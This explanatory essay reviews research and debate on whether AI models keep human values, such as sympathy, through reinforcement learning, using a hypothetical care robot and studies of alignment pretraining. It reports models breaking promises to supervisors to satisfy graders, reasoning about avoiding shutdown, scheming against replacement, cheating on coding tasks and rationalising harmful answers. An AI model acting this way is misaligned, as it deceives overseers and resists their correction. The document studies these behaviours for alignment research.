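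Few people keep records of how their values change. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that most dialogue in training data is short or consists of messages sent at different times. Diaries and journals, however, cover changes over months or years, and the researchers are exploring whether they can simulate such changes by simulating daily diary entries.

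The commenter also suggested that a model with a short memory could make up for it by taking good notes. Byrnes replied by imagining people who have never heard of linear algebra trying to invent it, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would fail however good the notes were, because it takes much longer than an hour to get comfortable with so many connected ideas. He expects the same problem for a model whose weights no longer change, since everything it has learned since training has to fit into the text in front of it. His argument seems more convincing for mathematics than for Anna's case. "My mother likes the robot" is a short note, and a model that reads it may well predict less guilt. A technology that changed marriage, childhood and work all at once would be harder to capture in notes, as linear algebra is.

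### How reinforcement learning could dilute human values

Reinforcement learning changes language models' values after pretraining, and Byrnes expects it to weaken what they learned from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that training on human ratings roughly preserves the text's proportion of lasting kindness to kindness that would end at the first opportunity. Training on tasks that a program can check rewards whatever succeeds, which he thinks favors the second kind. Models would then become more competent, but a smaller share of their kindness would last. Developers could reduce this effect by fixing tasks that models can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

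Byrnes takes the argument further with a thought experiment. Millions of language models live in a virtual world inside a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and are supposed to make as much progress as humanity has since 30,000 BC. They receive no new human text, and there has to be some way to decide which of their new ideas are worth keeping. If they keep whatever seems right to them, he expects errors to pile up. So the ideas have to pass some test of success, and as the models learn more and more from that test, the influence of pretraining "would get diluted away".

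If each century in the box added as much training as the original pretraining, the human text would make up half of all training after one century and 1 percent after 99. Another commenter replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout. If character training made up 5 percent of every century's training, its share of the total would rise toward 5 percent while the share of human text kept shrinking. The commenter added that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. For example, if Anna loves her mother, she will notice when her mother gets lonely and may visit more often.

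A training stage's influence on a model isn't necessarily proportional to its share of the training. Byrnes himself says that in current models, reinforcement learning could use far more computing power than pretraining without making pretraining irrelevant. Researchers therefore need to measure how fast values learned from text fade.

### What researchers have measured so far

Some leanings from pretraining last through later training, as they do in reward models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave one model extra pretraining text about well-behaved AIs. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behavior, that model gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model without the extra text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior learned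 in earlier fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining is much harder to erase. But in a 2026 study reviewed in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), some effects of training on text about well-behaved AIs between pretraining and post-training faded as the model learned new abilities.

The closest test of Byrnes's prediction comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that targeted abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks and company leadership that prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise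 to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. So the late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded, rather than just making the model less honest. A test of honesty would miss this whenever the model assumed that the testers rewarded honesty. In coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, though by different amounts in different tests.

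Another measurement is evidence against a steady decline. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 76 scenarios to 16 versions of Olmo 3 7B from different points in its post-training. They counted answers that showed reasoning such as how to avoid shutdown or hide unwanted behavior. The share of these answers rose from 25 percent after instruction tuning to 38 percent after preference tuning and 46 percent early in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then fell to 12 percent by the end.

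The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two AI judges agreed on only 69 percent of answers on average, and on 55 percent at the peak. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have hit the limit before giving an answer that would have counted.

Khursheed and colleagues tested something close to the proposal for continued character training. They trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution with rules such as being honest and avoiding harm. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the same model without character training. After 120 steps, the two models' rates were almost the same. When the researchers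 kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65 percent. In a separate experiment with coding tasks that rewarded cheating, continued rewards for following the constitution didn't reduce cheating at all.

The model's existing values affected how it learned, but not in the way the commenter hoped. In 92 percent of its harmful answers, the model's reasoning included an argument that its rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife is "just a small weapon". Without character training, the figure was 34 percent. Some of the training's effect survived, as the model still cheated less than the original on written tasks, though not on coding tasks. The test was also harsh, because the rewards directly opposed the rules. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026)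 found that rewarding beneficial behavior in many settings can produce good behavior in situations not used in training.

Byrnes has described results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a model trained only by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with no pretraining, wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning had become unrecognizable in any language and the model still wasn't ruthless. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly reason in nonstandard and occasionally illegible language, which can happen because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scores only the final answer. Most of their reasoning is still readable, so they don't yet provide the test he describes.

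## Which human drives a copy should keep

Suppose the company that makes Anna's care robot could give it any human drive. The robot has to know when Anna's mother is hungry, but feeling hungry wouldn't help it cook. If it feared being switched off, it might hide a fault from the engineer. If it felt spite, it might serve her cold soup after she complained. But if it had no sympathy for her and no wish to be liked, it would have no reason of its own to be kind.

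An AI needs information about nearly all human drives to predict what people want, but it probably shouldn't be motivated by most of them. It could be an advantage if training on text doesn't instill some of them. Dearnaley worries that models pick up too many human drives from text, while Byrnes worries that future AIs will lack the few that make people kind.

### Cooperation with something in return

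In *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, Dearnaley calls people who cooperate *allied* rather than *aligned*, because evolution made them want something in return. An employee and her boss may each act as if they cared about the other's interests, until she resigns or he lays her off. Dearnaley thinks the closest thing to real alignment among people is a grandmother's love, because a woman past menopause, unlike a younger mother, doesn't have to weigh the child she has against children she could still have.

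A model trained on human writing learns to imitate people's pretense of loyalty. Alliances between people last because each side has something to offer. A superintelligent AI could do everything better than people can, so it would have nothing to gain by staying loyal if its loyalty were like an employee's.

Dearnaley infers too quickly what a motive is from why it evolved. Sympathy may have evolved because it helped our ancestors spread their genes, but people also feel it for strangers who will never repay them. The receptionists who wrote to the owners of lost wallets had little to gain, and a model can learn from text about people like them too. Still, Dearnaley's argument only requires that text contain a good deal of deceit and power seeking, which it clearly does.

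His remedy is extra training text that shows humans as they are, alongside AIs that want what is best for humans and nothing for themselves. If everyone in the text were selfless, the model wouldn't know what the people it was supposed to help were like, and it might reject them once it found out. Once a model had trained on this text, developers would only have to convince it that it is an AI, which is true. He guesses that this might take about a trillion tokens, more than six times the size of C4.

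*Constitutional AI Alignment*, Dearnaley's draft constitution for an AI, describes the AI's character in first-person statements. The AI loves humanity and would gladly hand over its work to a better successor. It understands the fear of death well enough to play a character who fears death, but it drops the role when anything important is at stake. Dearnaley thinks a constitution can be fairly short because it only has to point to ideas about care and harm that the model already learned from human text. Under this plan, the model learns about human values from text, and developers choose which of them it acts on.

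### Pretraining on well-behaved AIs

The January 2026 experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* tested part of this remedy. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lectures about AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

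The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether the effect carried over.

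| Pretraining text | Bad choices in situations the documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

These results are from before post-training. A model guessing at random would choose badly half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent is weak evidence that bad examples do harm. The fall to 9 percent is a much clearer effect, and it carried over to the other situations.

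The result in the second row of the table doesn't fully fit Dearnaley's diagnosis. The filter removed text about AIs and villainous nonhuman minds, but left plenty about greedy and deceitful people. The model trained on the filtered text still made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. So some of the bad behavior seems to come from what people write about AIs rather than from evolved human selfishness.

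Much of the benefit lasted through post-training, and developers may not have to train a model from scratch to get it. Post-trained models made bad choices 13.2 percent of the time when the good examples appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2 percent of the time when a tenth as many appeared only at the end. The extra text lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

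Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has seen it before. The documents about well-behaved AIs may have helped partly for this reason, since they often show an AI considering the bad option before refusing it.

The experiments measured which of two described actions a small model picks, which is far from showing what a capable AI would do over a long task. They didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which is the kind of training Byrnes expects to dilute human values. The extra text also didn't prevent a known problem in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general.

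Stories about well-behaved AIs are ambiguous in the same way as the woman's lunches, because an AI that has behaved well so far may be kind or may be waiting for its chance. In an online discussion of the experiments, one participant suggested adding some very long stories, and others set centuries later, in which the AI has had obvious opportunities to betray people and hasn't taken them.

### Getting caught and doing wrong

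Byrnes is writing about a different kind of AI. It would learn mainly by reinforcement learning, as he believes the brain does, and its programmers would have to write its reward function. In *Reward Function Design*, he explains why penalizing the care robot whenever engineers see it lie would fail. The robot couldn't tell this apart from a penalty for getting caught lying, and it would still benefit from lies that nobody noticed. He expects such an AI to learn to avoid getting caught, and eventually to look for bigger things it can get away with.

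People can also get away with things, but they often hold back. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a button every day and promises that nobody will ever know if he presses it. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth, it would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea. He would press it on the first day and refuse on the tenth.

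An AI that learned only from outward results might keep pressing, since pressing had always been rewarded. Byrnes thinks people differ because their thoughts can themselves be rewarding or unpleasant. He would find it unpleasant to think of the aliens dying, and to imagine how his friends would see him, even though they would never find out. He suspects that many people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day, and that pride is the pleasant form of this habit.

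This worry applies less to today's assistants, which are kind largely because they imitate kind people. Byrnes extends the argument to future language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. In that case, the innate drives missing from text would matter a great deal, because imitation would no longer make up for them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls for more research on which reward functions wouldn't produce ruthless agents.

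### A reward function with sympathy in it

Human social instincts seem to be an example of such a reward function, but Byrnes doesn't want to copy all of them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he would keep *Sympathy Reward*, which makes us feel good when a friend feels good, and *Approval Reward*, which makes us feel good when a friend thinks well of us. He would leave out the pleasure people take in provoking an enemy or seeing one suffer. Engineers would therefore have to copy his proposed circuit without the part that reverses its effect for enemies.

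Even sympathy is dangerous by itself. A robot that wanted only for Anna's mother to feel good might put her on a heroin drip, and Byrnes fears that a powerful AI would do something similar to everyone. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI ashamed to override people's wishes. But it also produces status seeking, which he would rather leave out. A robot that wanted Anna's approval might falsely tell her that her mother had eaten lunch. A much more powerful AI might alter people's brains to make them admire it more.

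Byrnes therefore wants the AI to take pride in *being* honest, which is different from wanting to seem honest. He compares two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine expert. Bob's friends may admire wine experts, or Bob may love wine so much that he comes to admire people who know about it and wants to be like them. Byrnes hopes that an AI with an innate dislike of confusion would come to admire clear and honest thinkers in the second way. He notes that this describes his own temperament and wonders whether that is why he likes the idea.

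Engineers would also have to specify whom the AI should care about. Many people feel for teddy bears as well as for one another. An AI that cared about teddy bears would waste resources on them, and one that didn't care about people would be far worse. To direct its sympathy at people, engineers might have the AI watch a lot of video of them, then find its concepts of human emotions and link those to reward, though nobody has shown that this works.

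Engineers also have to decide whether the AI's values should keep changing. If they let all of them change, even the judgment that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AI will want after it invents new technologies. If they make some permanent, they prevent moral progress and may end up with rules that fail in a very different world. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable. His favorite plan is to build an AI that works out the truth about the risks of superintelligence and explains it to people. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

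If Byrnes is right, the loss is serious only for a few social drives. An AI only has to predict when people want water, so engineers don't need a precise account of thirst for its reward function. They do need one of sympathy, because Byrnes wants them to build it in, and no book yet states the rule for it.

### How human an AI has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. They conclude that building a superintelligent AI this way would end in disaster, because it could create the world it most wanted, which people would find worthless.

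The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, examined this argument in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself. He finds it plausible, but not certain, that AIs will have strange drives. Pretraining gives models human concepts such as goodness, and their motives can then draw on these concepts. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't aim at it. Developers have also found it fairly easy to make assistants that behave reasonably. But Carlsmith also quoted a model's written reasoning about whether to cheat, which kept returning to meaningless phrases about "illusions" and "marinade".

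Carlsmith mainly objects to the inference that an AI with strange drives would cause disaster. He thinks it assumes that the AI will become an all-powerful ruler whose every flaw shapes the future. He wouldn't trust a human in that position either, so giving an AI human drives wouldn't make it trustworthy enough. He would rather developers build AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI might refuse an immoral order, but it wouldn't resist being retrained or shut down.

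An AI like this can behave strangely in some situations as long as it isn't dangerous in the ones it will actually meet. Carlsmith compares such an AI to image recognition software. Someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that the software labels it a school bus, yet the software still works well on most new photographs.

An audience member objected that a powerful AI would search for very unusual options, where small differences in values matter most. Carlsmith took this seriously, but he thinks the danger is greater for an AI that tries to maximize something than for one that simply refuses to do certain things. Someone whose idea of honesty differs slightly from yours may still be safe to deal with. Another questioner described a race in which developers switch to a completely new kind of AI within weeks. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for the old kind might then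 fail.

Being human-like could also make an AI less safe. Developers test, retrain and replace models in ways that few people would accept for themselves. If pretraining leads a model to react as a person would, it may resent or resist this treatment. This supports Dearnaley's view that the survival instinct is one of the drives an AI should understand but not have.

### Learning values from evolutionary psychology

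Dearnaley still wants AIs to study human drives closely. He imagines AIs that already want to help people and set out to learn what people value, which researchers call *value learning*. They would need a starting definition of human values, and he suggests taking it from evolutionary psychology, which explains behavior through natural selection. Human values would then be the preferences that evolution gave people, from a liking for flowers to a sense of fairness. Under these preferences, some outcomes rank clearly, with everyone's death near the bottom, but many others have no ranking, so societies could settle those differently.

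As for the AI's own motives, Dearnaley compares an AI to a beaver's dam, which evolution shaped to serve the beavers and which has no interests of its own. He thinks a base model has no survival instinct either, but writes characters who each want to survive. When an assistant schemes to avoid replacement, he suspects the behavior comes from one of these characters. This fits the Anthropic study, in which the base model ranked resisting shutdown higher than the assistant did.

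One critic replied that copying human values wouldn't make an AI safe, because those values include self-preservation and, more dangerously, ambition and the wish to dominate. Dearnaley answered that most people believe nobody should kill a human, and especially that nobody should kill them. An AI isn't human, so in Dearnaley's view it should keep the general rule and drop the special concern for itself. This is a sensible way to divide the survival instinct, but evolution explains both parts equally well. Dearnaley keeps only the general rule because people are building the AI for their own benefit.

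The critic also pointed out that evolution made people loyal to their own group, so an AI that took its values from evolutionary psychology might learn to favor one tribe over another. Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. The critic answered that technologically advanced groups are destroying each other right now.

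Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and that the field can't settle what an AI should do when an evolved desire, such as the love of sugar, harms people in modern conditions. In such cases he would have the AI ask what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is close to the ideal reflection his definition was meant to replace.

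Another reader objected to Dearnaley's claim that people shouldn't give AIs any moral weight. He regards moral weight as an evolved compromise between beings with competing interests, so an AI that wants nothing for itself doesn't need it. The reader replied that if an AI could suffer, its suffering would matter whether or not it had evolved. An AI with fewer human drives might suffer less, but nobody knows which drives, if any, suffering depends on.

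An AI would still have some reason to protect itself even if we perfectly separated the human drives it should keep from those it shouldn't. A robot that wants only to look after Anna's mother can't cook her dinner while it is switched off, so it has some reason to stay on. Dearnaley expects reinforcement learning to strengthen self-preservation for this reason. He wants the robot to value its own existence only as a means of helping people, and to cooperate if they decide they would be better off without it.
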